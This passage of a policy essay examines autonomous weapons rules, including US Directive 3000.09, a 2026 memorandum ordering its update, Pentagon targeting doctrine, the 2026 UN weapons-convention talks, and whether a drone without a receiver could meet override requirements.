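The public knows little about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. The Pentagon could easily keep a waiver secret in the same way.

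In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. It may have done so without an announcement, as it did when it revised its targeting doctrine in April. The 2023 text is therefore the best public guide to the rules, but it may no longer be the latest version.

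The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. It also requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. An override would help meet the first requirement, but the second is a reason to close any channel that an outsider could use to trigger it. A drone that relies on radio cannot meet the second requirement if it is taken literally, because an enemy with a powerful enough jammer can degrade the drone.

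The reference to companies followed a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use the technology in any way it considered lawful. The memorandum addresses the same worry about suppliers that European governments had over the F-35, but it protects only the US government.

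Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026) said the update to the directive could radically alter US policy. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favoured a narrower update to the directive's definitions. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth that a quick revision would endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

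### Officials who would relax human approval

The revised targeting doctrine anticipates weapons with less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the current practice it describes, a human initiates the action. The change would in effect replace human approval with a human veto. The doctrine also suggests that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

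This forecast appears in a chapter on the future and does not permit the military to field such weapons now. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be true of current practice even if the doctrine prepares for a different practice in the future.

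Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, took a similar position at a conference in 2026. AP reports that he could imagine AI choosing which targets to hit, but said people must first be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". Under this approach, the human decision is whether to trust the weapon, and commanders make it before launch.

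Britain may be considering a similar change. The Russian news article *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* (72news.ru) mentions, in one sentence, a Financial Times report that Britain could let AI choose targets in war. It gives no details, so it is weak evidence of British policy.

The military argument for relaxing human approval is strongest for defence against fast attacks, like the ballistic missiles that Patriot faced in 2003, although a veto does little good if operators trust a wrong display. The argument is weaker for an attack on a petrol station or a parked truck, where waiting a few minutes may make no difference.

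### The UN talks

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions to protect civilians. Countries disagree over whether these weapons also need rules of their own.

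In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports the agreement but does not quote its wording on human control, intervention or deactivation. The group's 2023 report, also adopted by consensus, gives some idea of what its members could accept. It recommended that states, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. It also called for training operators, but did not include an override among these measures.

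The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted such rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, although it has tried autonomous weapons itself. A country at war can consistently do both, since it may not want to give up a weapon unless its enemy must too.

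Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one country can block them. Russian objections to the procedural rules forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The delegates finally agreed after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

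Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that binding rules were still possible. They are still possible, but any of the countries that resisted them in 2026 can do so again in 2028. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that a diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a negotiating mandate. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that the Red Cross had wanted countries to draft binding rules within a year. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. In its 2021 position, it also called for effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time. Stop Killer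 Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control.

Supporters of binding rules worry that existing law is hard to apply when a commander does not know exactly what a weapon will hit or when. The UN human rights office adds that if governments do not ban weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could acquire them. A treaty could reduce the supply of finished weapons and parts, though it would not stop a criminal from building such a weapon.

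There are also good reasons to prefer national rules. Countries can write detailed requirements for weapons they know well, test the weapons in secret and change the requirements as technology improves. They may also doubt that an enemy would obey a treaty, since an inspector cannot easily tell from the outside whether a drone's software selects targets. But a government can loosen its own rules just as quickly. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite its directive, and other countries have no power to enforce it.

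Some observers and former military officials want countries to prepare for talks outside the convention, InfoCom reports. Governments banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, without the agreement of the United States, Russia or China. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, so a separate treaty might attract many members. But it would not bind the countries that stayed out, which would probably include some of the largest producers.

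### Could a weapon with no receiver comply?

A drone with no receiver cannot be overridden after launch, so it is a useful test of whether a rule requires an override or only limits set before launch. The table assumes that the drone is armed, selects its own targets and disarms itself after a set time.

| Rule or proposal | Could the drone comply? |
|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, general requirements | Probably, through limits set before launch |
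| Directive 3000.09, operator-supervised class | No, because nobody can end its attack |
| "Governable" principle | Yes, if automatic deactivation or grounding the whole type is enough |
| June 2026 memorandum | Only if corrections between missions are enough |
| UN experts' 2023 recommendations | Yes, through limits on target, time, area and scale |
| Red Cross position | No, because nobody can supervise it or intervene |

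The directive's general requirements allow the drone to respond to a problem by ending its attack instead of asking the operator. It is less certain whether the drone meets the requirement for clear deactivation procedures, because operators can switch it off on the ground but the text does not specify that they must be able to do so in flight. The drone would still need the senior review, where officials could reject it or insist on a receiver.

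If a person picks a fixed target instead, the drone becomes semi-autonomous and does not need the review. Under the directive, target selection therefore matters more than the missing communications link. That is sensible because, in the earlier example with invented numbers, letting software choose the target added 20 times as much expected harm as removing the receiver.

If a rule required only a receiver for stop commands, a manufacturer could comply by fitting a cheap radio that almost never works under jamming. A better rule would require manufacturers to show how often a stop command gets through against a realistic jammer, and how often a forged one is accepted. It would also have to ensure that the operator can learn that the attack has gone wrong before the drone arrives.
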